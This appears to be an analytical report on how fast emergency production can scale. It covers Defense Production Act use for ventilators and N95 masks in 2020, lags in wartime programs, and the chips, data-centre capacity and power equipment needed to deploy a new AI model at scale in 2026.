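During the Korean War, Congress put these powers into the Defense Production Act of 1950, and it later extended them to natural disasters and other emergencies. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) describes the law's three main parts, including Titles I and III. Title I lets agencies put priority ratings on contracts and order a company to reserve capacity, divert materials to another use or limit how much of something it uses. Title III lets the government pay for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy.

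Title VII gives competing companies some protection from antitrust law when they make voluntary agreements, such as a plan for sharing scarce supplies. It also protects a company from lawsuits by customers whose orders it has delayed to fill a rated order.

By the end of September 2020, agencies had placed ratings on 25 contracts for medical supplies, initially worth about $3.3 billion, and had committed more than $637 million to 18 projects to expand production. A year later, according to GAO, the totals were 73 rated contracts and orders, some for vaccine manufacturing, and 60 expansion projects. The only voluntary agreement dated from August 2020 and covered the distribution of medical supplies.

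The health department had little practice with these powers. Only three of its 20 contracting officers had used priority ratings. In a 2019 pandemic exercise, participants were unsure how the Act applied to medical shortages. The department had not carried out the exercise's recommendations by the time the real pandemic began. In 2008, GAO had advised several departments to consider rating contracts in advance for items they would probably need in an emergency.

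### Ventilators from car companies

In March 2020 officials feared that the federal stockpile would run out of ventilators. The health department put priority ratings on nine contracts for 180,906 of them, at an initial cost of $2.34 billion. In two of the contracts, for nearly 80,000 ventilators in total, a ventilator company worked with a carmaker that had spare capacity.

General Motors (GM) and Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle, announced a partnership on 20 March. A week later President Trump used the Act to order GM to make ventilators, though the two companies were already preparing a GM plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Their contract of 8 April was for 30,000 ventilators at $489 million, and the first left Kokomo in mid-April. Ford and General Electric (GE) signed a $336 million contract for 50,000 on 16 April. Both teams finished around the end of August, about six weeks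 after Ford and GE's original deadline.

Both carmakers worked from existing ventilator designs. GM built a simpler version of Ventec's machine, and Ford built one that GE had licensed from Airon, a small company in Florida. The British government, by contrast, first asked manufacturers for a completely new design, as Kahn reports. Dyson, which makes vacuum cleaners, produced one in ten days but still needed regulators to approve it, and by late April the government no longer wanted it.

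GM took only about four weeks from announcing the partnership to shipping ventilators, but that was too slow for the first wave. In New York State, the number of Covid-19 patients in hospital peaked in mid-April, just as the first machines were leaving Kokomo. Doctors were also finding that many patients did well with oxygen alone or when nurses turned them onto their stomachs. As demand fell, the health department cut two of its nine contracts. Philips, another supplier, delivered only 12,300 of the 43,000 ventilators it had agreed to make.

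Ordering too many ventilators was still reasonable in March. The nine contracts cost about 0.13 percent of one month's US output, and running out would have meant letting patients die. But ventilators are of little use without staff trained to run them, and the government could not get more trained staff through factory orders.

### Masks and filter fabric

The shortage of N95 respirators lasted much longer. These are close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 percent of fine airborne particles. In March 2020 the health department estimated that the country might need up to 3.5 billion of them in a year of severe pandemic. The federal stockpile held about 1 percent of that.

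3M, the largest American mask producer, had kept some machines idle for such an emergency. By using them, it doubled its worldwide output to almost 100 million masks a month within about two months. Its American plants made roughly 35 million a month of that total. It needed new machines to increase output further.

Other companies, such as clothing manufacturers, could switch quickly to sewing cloth masks, but they could not make N95s without meltblown fabric, a mat of very fine plastic fibres with an electric charge that helps trap particles. Few companies built the machines that make this fabric, and a new production line could take half a year or more to build and install.

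Officials put priority ratings on 12 contracts and orders for about 889 million respirators. From 29 March, government-arranged flights delivered supplies from overseas factories in days instead of weeks. On 10 April the federal disaster agency, FEMA, restricted exports of some protective equipment.

In early April the government asked 3M to stop exporting American-made N95s to Canada and Latin America. 3M warned that other countries might retaliate and leave the United States with fewer masks. Within days they agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks, mostly from its factories in China, and could keep exporting. FEMA had received that number by 10 September, according to GAO.

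Building new capacity was much slower, as the agencies' own projections from September 2020 show:

| Product | Extra production expected by January 2021 | Extra annual production once complete |
|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 450 million | 822 million |
| Surgical masks | none | 100 million |
| Gloves | 225 million | 450 million |
| Testing swabs | 422 million | 953 million |
| Ventilator components | none | 7.8 million |

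Of the 18 expansion projects, 12 were due to finish between January and November 2021. FEMA did not expect the supply of medical N95s to catch up with demand until January 2021. By September 2021, federal projects had raised production capacity by over 50 million N95s a month. Companies that received help under the Act generally told GAO that this help got them materials sooner and let them expand faster than they could have on their own.

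### Could the government have done better?

William Janeway, an economist and Eliot's son, argued in Project Syndicate that the United States had repeated the early confusion of the Second World War, even though its task in 2020 was much easier because the government needed only a few products and everyone knew which ones. In the early 1940s the army and navy had competed by inflating priority ratings, whereas in 2020 the states and federal agencies competed by offering higher prices. An N95 mask that had cost less than $1 soon cost more than $6. Trump had used the Act to order ventilators and masks but had not set up a system to distribute them by medical need.

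States bid against each other partly because Trump had told governors in March to try getting the equipment themselves. New York paid almost $250,000 for a portable X-ray machine that normally cost $30,000 to $80,000. The historian Mark Wilson told Kahn that states had also bid against each other in the Civil War, when they had to equip their own regiments.

The main reply to Janeway is that ordering production does not create the machines it requires. Biddle and Biddle warned in April 2020 that bottlenecks deep in the supply chain might make mobilization take longer than people expected. Janeway also credits the Controlled Materials Plan with much of the growth in aircraft production, but that claim is hard to defend given Landon-Lane and Rockoff's monthly figures.

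Janeway is right about the masks that already existed. A single federal buyer could have ended most of the bidding within days and sent masks to the hospitals with the most patients. Higher prices can encourage companies to produce more, but while the supply of filter fabric was fixed, they mostly determined who got the masks.

Better distribution would not have produced many more masks in spring 2020, but the government could have ordered machines sooner. If a fabric line takes nine months to get running, one ordered in late January instead of April would have been running by late October, before the winter wave. Even that order would have been too late for the first wave, when only a larger stockpile or more idle machines could have helped.

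Faster orders also do more harm when officials misjudge what they need. In 1942 some locomotive works switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and the government built factories that it could not supply with workers or materials. The excess ventilators of 2020 mainly cost money. But ventilators and masks both use filter material, so a much larger ventilator order might have made the mask shortage worse.

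## What remained when money was no object: the cases compared

General Motors shipped its first ventilators about four weeks after announcing its partnership with Ventec, while Britain took four and a half years to turn the Daventry trial into a working radar chain. Much of the difference comes from how much already existed when each program began. The table compares the main programs, with the months since the start event in brackets.

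| Program | Start event | First use | Mass deployment | New? | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain Home radar | Daventry trial, February 1935 | May 1937 (27) | September 1939 (54) | Yes | Building the stations |
| SCR-584 radar | Radiation Laboratory opens, November 1940 | February 1944 (39) | August 1944 (45) | Yes | Redesign and tooling for production |
| Proximity fuze | American work begins, August 1940 | January 1943 (29) | August 1944 (48) | Yes | Making a radio that survived firing, then making it reliably |
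| Penicillin | Mouse experiment, May 1940 | February 1941 (9) | June 1944 (48) | Yes | Growing the mould in deep tanks |
| Synthetic rubber | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Mid-1942 (6) | End of 1943 (24) | No | Building the plants |
| Liberty ships | Program announced, January 1941 | End of 1941 (12) | December 1942 (23) | No | Building the yards |
| T-34 tank | First large order, June 1940 | June 1941 (12) | Late 1942 (28) | New model of a known weapon | Getting more factories to make it |
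| Covid vaccines, US | Virus sequence, January 2020 | December 2020 (11) | May 2021 (16) | New vaccines on existing platforms | Large trials and safety follow-up |

The dates for mass deployment are matters of judgement. The date for the fuze and the SCR-584 is August 1944, when guns using both were shooting down most of the flying bombs that reached them. The end of 1943 seems fair for synthetic rubber, because unused stocks were piling up by early 1944. The totals include avoidable delays, such as the Treasury's slow funding of Chain Home, so they are upper limits on the residual lag, the time that money could not have removed.

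The new inventions (the two radars, the fuze and penicillin) took 45 to 54 months to reach mass deployment, compared with 23 to 28 for rubber, ships and tanks. Part of that gap comes from when the count starts, which is the decision to build for ships and tanks but the beginning of research for the SCR-584 and the fuze. Counting from the army's order, the SCR-584 took 28 months, the same as the T-34. Counting from the navy's letter of intent to Crosley, the fuze took 33 months. Being new added 15 to 17 months before anyone was ready to order these two devices in quantity, and at most a few months afterwards.

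### Four kinds of delay

Most of the delay came from waiting for natural processes to finish, building plant and tools, training and organising people, or problems that people could find only by trying.

A natural clock is a process whose speed nobody controls, such as the growth of a mould or the appearance of side effects. The vaccine trials are the clearest example. Pfizer's large trial took 137 days from first injection to authorization, about two-fifths of the total time from the publication of the virus's sequence. Natural clocks matter most when everything else is fast. A trial of the same length would have taken up less than a tenth of the penicillin program.

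Construction took longer in most of the wartime programs. Builders needed about nine months for a shell-filling plant, a year to get a shipyard producing properly, and 18 months for a fairly simple butadiene plant. Unlimited money mostly bought more plants at once and did much less to speed up each one. The governments that avoided this wait started early or used existing plants.

Training and organisation also took years, but they often caused no delay because they could overlap with construction. The RAF began testing its reporting system in 1936, three years before the radar chain was complete. The American army in Hawaii left this work too late to be ready when Japan attacked. Vaccination was slow in the winter of 2020–21 partly because training and organisation were again left too late.

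The T-34 is hard to classify. Factories that had already made parts of the tank completed their first whole one within weeks of the order, while the Krasnoye Sormovo shipyard took a year to reach its planned rate. The difference suggests that the shipyard lacked experience, although it also lacked machinery and reliable suppliers.

Butadiene provides the best evidence on problems discovered by running a process, because some plants made it from alcohol and others from petroleum, all for the same government. The alcohol plants exceeded their rated capacity, while most of the petroleum plants, whose processes were new at full scale, fell far short of theirs or started late. Planners cannot predict how many months of faults a new process will have.

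These kinds overlap. Nine months passed between the SCR-584's first delivery and its first combat, while the army corrected faults, trained crews and shipped equipment. No surviving schedule shows exactly how much of the delay each caused.

### Growth after a demand shock

A lag measures how long people waited, but says little about how fast output rose once production had begun. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared growth before and after six sudden jumps in demand, in order to forecast how fast robot production could rise. They give each case a yearly multiplier, m. If m is 2, output doubles in a year. In general, the doubling time in months is

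12 × ln 2 / ln m.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time before, months | Doubling time after, months | Ratio of multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 | 8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 | 13 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | no growth | 5 | 4.7 |
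| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 80 | 30 | 1.2 |
| US and EU shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 | 1.7 |

The multipliers come from Denain and Rivière, and the other columns follow from them. Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks have sped up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". Rubber is far above that range. Drones are below it, although Denain and Rivière cite them as an example in the same sentence as the range.

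Leaving out rubber makes sense when forecasting output of an established product. American companies made very little synthetic rubber before the war, so the first few large plants multiplied output many times over. A few new plants can't do that in an industry that already makes millions of units. But for a product that hardly anyone makes yet, rubber may be the closest match of the six cases.

The case for leaving out drones is weaker, since they are the only robots in the table, but their growth figure looks doubtful. A multiplier of 1.32 a year means output grows only 2.3-fold in three years. Producers of FPV drones started in small workshops and reached more than two million a year, so their output almost certainly grew much faster. The multiplier probably describes a wider drone market in which military drones were a small part. If so, it is poor evidence for raising or lowering the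 range.

The range also depends on how the change in growth is measured. Dividing the growth multiplier after the shock by the one before it gives a larger effect for American tanks (1.7) than for drones (1.2). Comparing doubling times reverses the order, because by that measure growth became 2.7 times as fast for drones and 1.6 times as fast for tanks. American tank output was already more than doubling every year before the shock, which left less room for improvement on this measure.

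An average multiplier can also be badly misleading about any single year. Mark Harrison's totals for Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns rise from 6,600 in 1941 to 24,000 in 1943, an average multiplier of 1.91 a year, as in the table. But output rose 3.7-fold in 1942 and then fell slightly in 1943. Applying the average to 1941 output gives about 12,600 for 1942, half the true number. When an industry needs new factories, the average instead overestimates early output. Willow Run made no bombers for the first 20 months, and Denain and Rivière likewise expect robot output to stay near its current trend until new plants open.

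### The American aircraft program of 1917–1918

All the programs in the first table eventually worked, but the American attempt to build an air force in the First World War is usually described as a failure. According to *Lessons from the Last Great Power Wars*, a set of slides on industrial mobilization, the war ended before the United States could deliver "a single plane or artillery piece".

The United States had 132 military aircraft in April 1917, all obsolete, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *De Havilland DH-4*. France proposed an American force of 4,500 planes for 1918. American officials set a goal of 22,625 planes and 44,000 engines, which the museum's *WWI Production* calls unrealistic. The War Department assured Congress that the planes would be at the front by May 1918. On 24 July 1917 the president signed a law providing $640 million, the largest single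 sum Congress had granted up to then, according to Roads to the Great War (2022).

Money was not the problem. More than 27,000 soldiers worked in forests and lumber mills to supply wood for aircraft, and farmers planted 100,000 acres of castor beans for engine oil. The engine was a success too. Two engineers redesigned an experimental Packard engine into the 12-cylinder Liberty in five days, starting on 29 May 1917, and carmakers had built 17,935 by the end of 1918.

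The aircraft caused much more trouble. American aircraft makers had not adopted mass production, so many orders went to companies with roots in the car industry, according to the National Park Service's *Dayton Aviation and the First World War*. The officials chose British designs, but these had to take the Liberty engine. Curtiss, the largest American manufacturer, received an order for 2,000 Bristol fighters, which British engineers had designed around a smaller, lighter engine. The redesigned fighter was too heavy to be safe. The DH-4, a British bomber and observation plane, worked better with the new engine, but converting its drawings to American production standards delayed it, and its pressurized fuel tank tended to explode.

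The first American-built DH-4 reached France in May 1918, the month by which the War Department had promised to have the planes at the front. American airmen first flew it in combat in early August. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force says 1,213 had arrived in France by the end of the war. Another count is 1,885 shipped, of which 667 reached the front. The claim about planes is false by either count. The claim about artillery is also false, since 477 American-made guns had reached France by the armistice and about 130 had fired in battle. But about three-quarters of the planes sent to the front for American airmen were foreign, and most of those were French.

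Judged by first use, the program was fairly quick. The DH-4 flew in combat about 12 months after the funding law, roughly as long as the first Liberty ship took. At the armistice, factories were making more than 1,100 DH-4s a month, and the army then cancelled some 7,500 still on order. The First World War had ended less than 16 months after the law, sooner than any of the Second World War programs in the table reached mass deployment. If the Second World War had ended in May 1942, 16 months after the Liberty program began, historians might well call the Liberty ships a failure.

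The same government did much better with observation balloons. In April 1917 American factories could make only two or three a month. By November 1918 cotton mills were weaving enough cloth for ten a day. Up to two-thirds of the cloth in some early deliveries was defective, but the mills had cut the waste to about a tenth by the middle of 1918. A balloon has no engine, so once the mills had learned to make the cloth, the balloon makers had fewer problems left to find.

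### Can eight cases set a minimum?

The Covid vaccines were the fastest of the eight cases, reaching mass deployment in the United States in 16 months. The shortest possible time for a vaccine is therefore 16 months or less, but the table doesn't show how much less. If the next program were drawn at random from the same population as these eight, it would have a one-in-nine chance of being faster than all of them.

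But these eight programs are not a representative sample for predicting the next one. They are remembered as successes, and their emergencies lasted long enough for them to finish, unlike the aircraft program's. Six of them also come from the Second World War, mostly from a country with idle workers and factories that were not being bombed. A better-prepared government could be faster than any of them, and one whose factories were already busy could easily be slower.

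Choosing a single number has misled planners before. Hacker reports that American officials and industrialists between the wars expected mobilization to take 18 months, but it took several years. Eighteen months was a good estimate for one butadiene plant, but the whole economy needed longer because it had to build machine tools, then use them to equip factories, then train the workers.

A minimum time is more believable when it is based on the length of a known step than on a list of past programs. A two-dose vaccine trial needs about 80 days, regardless of how other crash programs turned out. A minimum for construction is weaker because builders can find faster methods, and Tesla's Shanghai plant took only eight months to reach trial production. There is no useful minimum for problems whose difficulty people discover only by trying to solve them. Two engineers designed the Liberty engine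 in five days, while hundreds of chemists spent much of the war failing to synthesize useful amounts of penicillin.

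## Running a new AI capability on computers that already exist

Manufacturers of ships, tanks and vaccines had to make every unit. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Kimi K2.6, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download, has a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer them in about seven minutes.

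A copy of an AI model needs chips to run, so the first limit on mass deployment is inference compute, the computing capacity used to run trained models. Companies have already installed millions of suitable chips in data centres. A new model could therefore be deployed without waiting for more chips to be made, if someone can get enough of the existing ones.

### What the chips could produce

Language models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Context length is the number of tokens the model must take into account at once. A short question needs very few, but a coding agent, which works through a programming task in many steps, may need whole files and a record of what it has already tried.

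Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Kimi K2.6 could run on all the Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips, about 3.4 million in racks of 72, made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

A rack answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, which takes so much arithmetic that the chips' computing speed limits how fast this stage runs. Then it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to read all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, along with stored data about the text so far. The arithmetic for a single token is small by comparison, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can be read from memory, usually limits this stage.

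Serving many users together helps because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI's idealized formula for the time one rack needs to serve B users is

t = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds.

The first expression is the time spent moving data, and the second is the time spent computing. The rack can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two. It produces about 1,150 tokens a second with one user, about 109,000 with 100 users, and about 670,000 with 869 users. Beyond 869 users, computing takes longer than moving data, and adding users no longer raises the rack's output.

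Real racks run slower than their rated speed. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model and concluded that the chips achieve about 65 percent of their rated computing speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth. It estimated that a GB200 rack can realistically produce about 400,000 tokens a second. This figure is partly an extrapolation, because most of the tests used far fewer chips than a full rack contains.

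Together, all 3.4 million chips could produce an estimated 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 0.5 billion with 128,000. Output falls by a factor of 40 when the input is 16 times as long because the work of relating each token to all the others grows roughly with the square of the context length.

### From tokens to workers

In 2025 Epoch AI worked out how many tokens an AI needs to do a day of human work. It used software tasks from METR, a research group that times how long people take to do the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Dividing a day's output by these figures gives the number of worker-equivalents:

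| Input tokens per request | Output tokens a second | Output tokens a day | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.7 quadrillion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 520 trillion | 65 million to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 43 trillion | 5 million to 54 million |

The full range, from 5 million to about 2 billion, is too wide to plan with. The middle row is probably the best guide for software work, because Epoch AI cites evidence that coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input. NVIDIA reports an average of about 27,000 for a test based on recorded coding sessions.

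Even the middle row is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because it combines GPT-5's token use with Kimi K2.6's speed. The two models score about equally on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5 could therefore need up to nine times as much arithmetic per token. A model with an important new ability might well be larger still, though newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task.

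GPT-5's token count may also include input. If so, the table has too few workers, because processing input takes much less compute than producing output. The supply estimate also treats each request as new, whereas an agent can often reuse stored data from its previous step. On the other hand, the table may have too many workers because it assumes that every rack is fully busy day and night.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Epoch AI also tried using the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. That comes to only 240,000 tokens a day and would make every number in the table at least three times larger. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers in 2025, with a 90 percent range of 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gave only about 100,000.

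These figures apply only to tasks that the model can already do, and more chips won't enable it to do others. They don't measure how many people AI could replace, partly because a project that takes a person all day is harder than eight separate one-hour tasks. They also don't show whether anyone could check and use so much work.

### Busy chips

American factories had idle capacity in 1939, but the existing chips are already in use. Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI systems worldwide process about 5 billion tokens a second. If a ninth of those are output, as in requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, worldwide output is roughly 0.55 billion tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could produce many times that with short inputs, but not with inputs of 128,000 tokens. They are also used for other work, including training new models.

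Epoch AI expects inference capacity for a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4 times a year. If that rate held through 2026, capacity would reach about 1.7 to 68 billion output tokens a second by the end of the year. Capacity for agents has recently grown faster. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it rose 4.6 times in a year when ordinary computing capacity rose 2.6 times.

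Demand seems to be growing faster than either, at about ten times a year by Epoch AI's rough indicators. That estimate may be too high. According to TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026), the number of tokens Google processed each month grew 6.7 times in a year, from 480 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion in the spring of 2026. But even that is about twice the rate at which Epoch AI expects supply to grow. Spare chips could take a long time to appear, so an emergency program would have to take chips from other users.

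### Who has the chips

The company that trained the model would start with its own share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the operational total at the end of 2025, and that the five laboratories with the most computing power together probably used less than half.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives later figures for each laboratory in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia's older H100 chips. It lists 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The total of 6.1 million is 38 percent of the world's supply if 16 million were operating, or about half if slow installation had kept the number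 down to 12 million.

A company could add capacity most quickly by diverting computing power from its own research. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between running models for users and developing new ones, so it could have roughly doubled its inference compute by suspending development, without anyone else's permission. That would be reasonable in a short crisis but more harmful in a race, because it would delay the next model.

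To go further, the company would have to rent computers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. Yet Colossus 1 holds only about 2 percent of the world's operational supply of AI computing. A company with a valuable enough model could keep outbidding other users, but much of the remaining capacity is under long-term contracts that it would have to buy out.

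A government would deal with fewer owners than the War Production Board did. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so an American program could reach about seven times as much of it as a Chinese one.

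American officials could also try putting a priority rating on an order for computing time, as they did for ventilators. This would work best for a single program, because if every agency with an AI project obtained a top rating, the ratings would soon be of as little use as they were in early 1942.

### What moving other users off would cost

Rental prices give a rough idea of the cost. Westenberg (2026), in *Is Compute the New Oil?*, reports that Amazon raised its price for a reserved H100 from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October. At the October price, renting 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the supply operating at the end of 2025, would cost about $7 billion a month. Operation Warp Speed committed about $13 billion in all of 2020, so a rich government could afford this for some time.

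The total cost would be higher than the bill, because such a large purchase would raise prices for everyone else and some users would lose far more than the rent they had been paying. For example, a company that runs its customer service on a rented model can't suspend that service for three months.

Officials could limit the damage by choosing which work to displace, which a priority rating alone would not determine. Meta and Google use many of their chips to select the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Outside analysts estimated that about half of Meta's chips were used this way in mid-2025. Cruder selection would cost the companies advertising revenue but would hardly harm most people.

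### Secure sites and older chips

Each data centre that runs the model is another place from which someone might steal it, and a thief needs only one copy of the file to have the whole model. If the new capability is dangerous or gives a military advantage, a government might therefore use only sites with strict physical security and carefully vetted staff, even if better-equipped commercial sites were available.

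Suppose that a government can reach the 72 percent of chips that are in the United States, trusts half of the sites there, and leaves half of the capacity at those sites to existing users. It then has 0.72 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 18 percent, of the total. If the Blackwell chips are distributed in the same way, the middle row of the table falls from 65–650 million worker-equivalents to about 12–120 million. Both one-half figures are guesses.

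Adding the world's other chips would make up less of the loss than one would expect from their number. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's peak computing power but about 73 percent of its capacity to run agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's research. Google's newest chips supplied another 14 percent of that capacity, and all other chips, including Nvidia's older ones, supplied about 13 percent. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on fast links between chips, which peak computing power does not measure. A government that counted its chips in H100-equivalents would therefore overestimate the older chips' capacity to run agents.

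Epoch AI estimates, using a model, that one GB300 does the work of eight H200s, a late version of the previous generation. But when researchers tested the GB300 on Kimi K3, a newer AI model, it reached only about half the predicted speed, so its real advantage may be smaller. The gap may be wider when measured per unit of electricity. NVIDIA claims that the GB300 can serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt. That is a manufacturer's best case, but *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, which designed the test, also reports a large improvement. Where electricity is scarce, it may be better to switch off the old chips.

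### Data centres and car plants

Reassigning chips to a new model resembles the conversion of the car industry in 1942, but it is much faster. Refitting a car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, while an operator can load a new model onto a suitable rack within an hour. Adapting the software to another company's chips might add several weeks. Switching back is just as easy, so a government could rehearse the change in advance or reverse it if it proved to be a mistake.

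Workers and managers at the converted car plants kept raising output for years, whereas a rack reaches nearly its full speed as soon as its software works properly. Better software can still increase a rack's output. In one technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises the rack's total output by 1.6 to 2 times, much as a better strain of mould got more penicillin out of the same tanks. Once engineers have used up such improvements, more output requires new chips and the power to run them.

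Taking capacity away from civilians is also harder with AI than it was with cars. When car production stopped, Americans kept driving the cars they already had. People can't stockpile AI answers in the same way, so those who depend on a model would notice its absence the same day.

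## Building more chips, power and robots in an emergency

Once an emergency program had taken all the chips it could from other users, it could get more computing power only by having more chips made. New chips need a factory to make them, a data centre to hold them and electricity to run them. Each of these usually takes years, and in 2026 the longest waits were for power equipment. If the new AI could also do physical work, somebody would have to build robots for it.

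### Waiting times in 2026

Buyers waited longest for large power-station gas turbines. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* lists delays of more than five years for some large turbines and 18 to 36 months for smaller ones. In July, the American manufacturer GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By late October, the company expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by year-end, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*. Customers worldwide ordered about 100 gigawatts from all manufacturers in 2025.

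Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, were nearly as slow to arrive. A power station needs large ones to feed the grid, and a data centre needs others to draw from it. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* cites a mid-2025 survey in which the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those used at power stations. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, cites an estimate of up to four years for high-capacity units, and Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) says orders can take more than three years. The 2026 figures are for the longest waits, not the average, so they don't prove that the typical wait has grown.

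Chip plants also take years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its first plant in Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about a year less. Both needed hundreds of specialized machines. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it has sold a few dozen a year. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, which come from separate factories run mostly by three companies. Even in a finished plant, a batch of advanced chips takes about three months or more to make.

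| Item | Time from order or start of construction |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | often more than 5 years |
| New plant for advanced chips | about 3.5 years in Arizona |
| Large transformer | about 2.5 years on average, up to 4 |
| Smaller gas turbine | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Data centre building | about 2 years |

The figure for data centres comes from *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), an article in an industry newsletter. If a data centre depends on a new large gas power station, a delay in getting the turbine delays the whole project. If the turbine takes 60 months to arrive and 6 more to install, a building that was ready after 24 months will stand without power for three and a half years.

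### Moving to the front of the queue

Much of the wait for a turbine is time spent in a queue. The average wait rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited by The Vanguard USA. Some grid equipment that utilities could once get in less than a year now takes three or four. A priority rating could therefore save a single program perhaps three years on a turbine from an American factory. The power station would then take about as long as the data centre, and a new chip plant, if needed, would take the longest.

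But every turbine that goes to the program delays another customer. If the government wanted to increase the total power supply by much, it would have to wait for manufacturers to expand. Wood Mackenzie expects turbine waits to start falling by 2027 as new factory capacity opens. But turbine makers also need scarce metals such as rhenium and hafnium, and people skilled in precision casting.

Some companies are already ordering equipment before they know they will need it. The oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from them. A government could take the same risk with turbines and transformers. If the emergency never came, it could probably resell standard models to utilities, which are waiting for them.

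In a short emergency, taking electricity from existing users would be faster. *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*, by Chen Li, reports an official forecast that Americans will use about 4,306 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026. Two percent of that would supply about 10 gigawatts continuously, roughly a year's growth in consumption. Getting this power to data centres would be difficult, because many are in regions where the lines are already full. But utilities size their systems for the few hours of highest demand, so a data centre that could shut down during those hours would need less new equipment.

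### The determinations of April 2026

On 20 April 2026 President Trump issued five determinations under the Defense Production Act, which are formal findings that let the government pay to expand production. They covered grid equipment, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and petroleum. The one on grid equipment, Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), calls the country's capacity to make and install this equipment "dangerously limited". It authorizes the energy secretary to buy equipment, promise future purchases and help finance factories, and it waives several of the Act's usual requirements. It covers transformers and the steel in their cores, a steel that only one American company makes.

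A determination does not provide any money. President Biden had issued one that included transformers in June 2022, as Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* points out, and buyers were still waiting years for them in 2026. Trump's officials could draw on $1 billion that Congress had set aside in July 2025, although some of it may already have gone to other projects. By late October they had announced plans for up to $742 million:

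| Purpose | Maximum, $ million |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power stations | 425 |
| Oil refineries | 150 |
| Coal export terminal in California | 75 |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | 50 |
| Gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | 42 |

The refinery figure comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), and the others from Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The power lines would get about 7 percent of the total, and none of these projects is a transformer factory. When Trump issued the determinations, Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Utility Dive that fossil fuel projects would crowd out investment in the grid. The announcements so far support his prediction.

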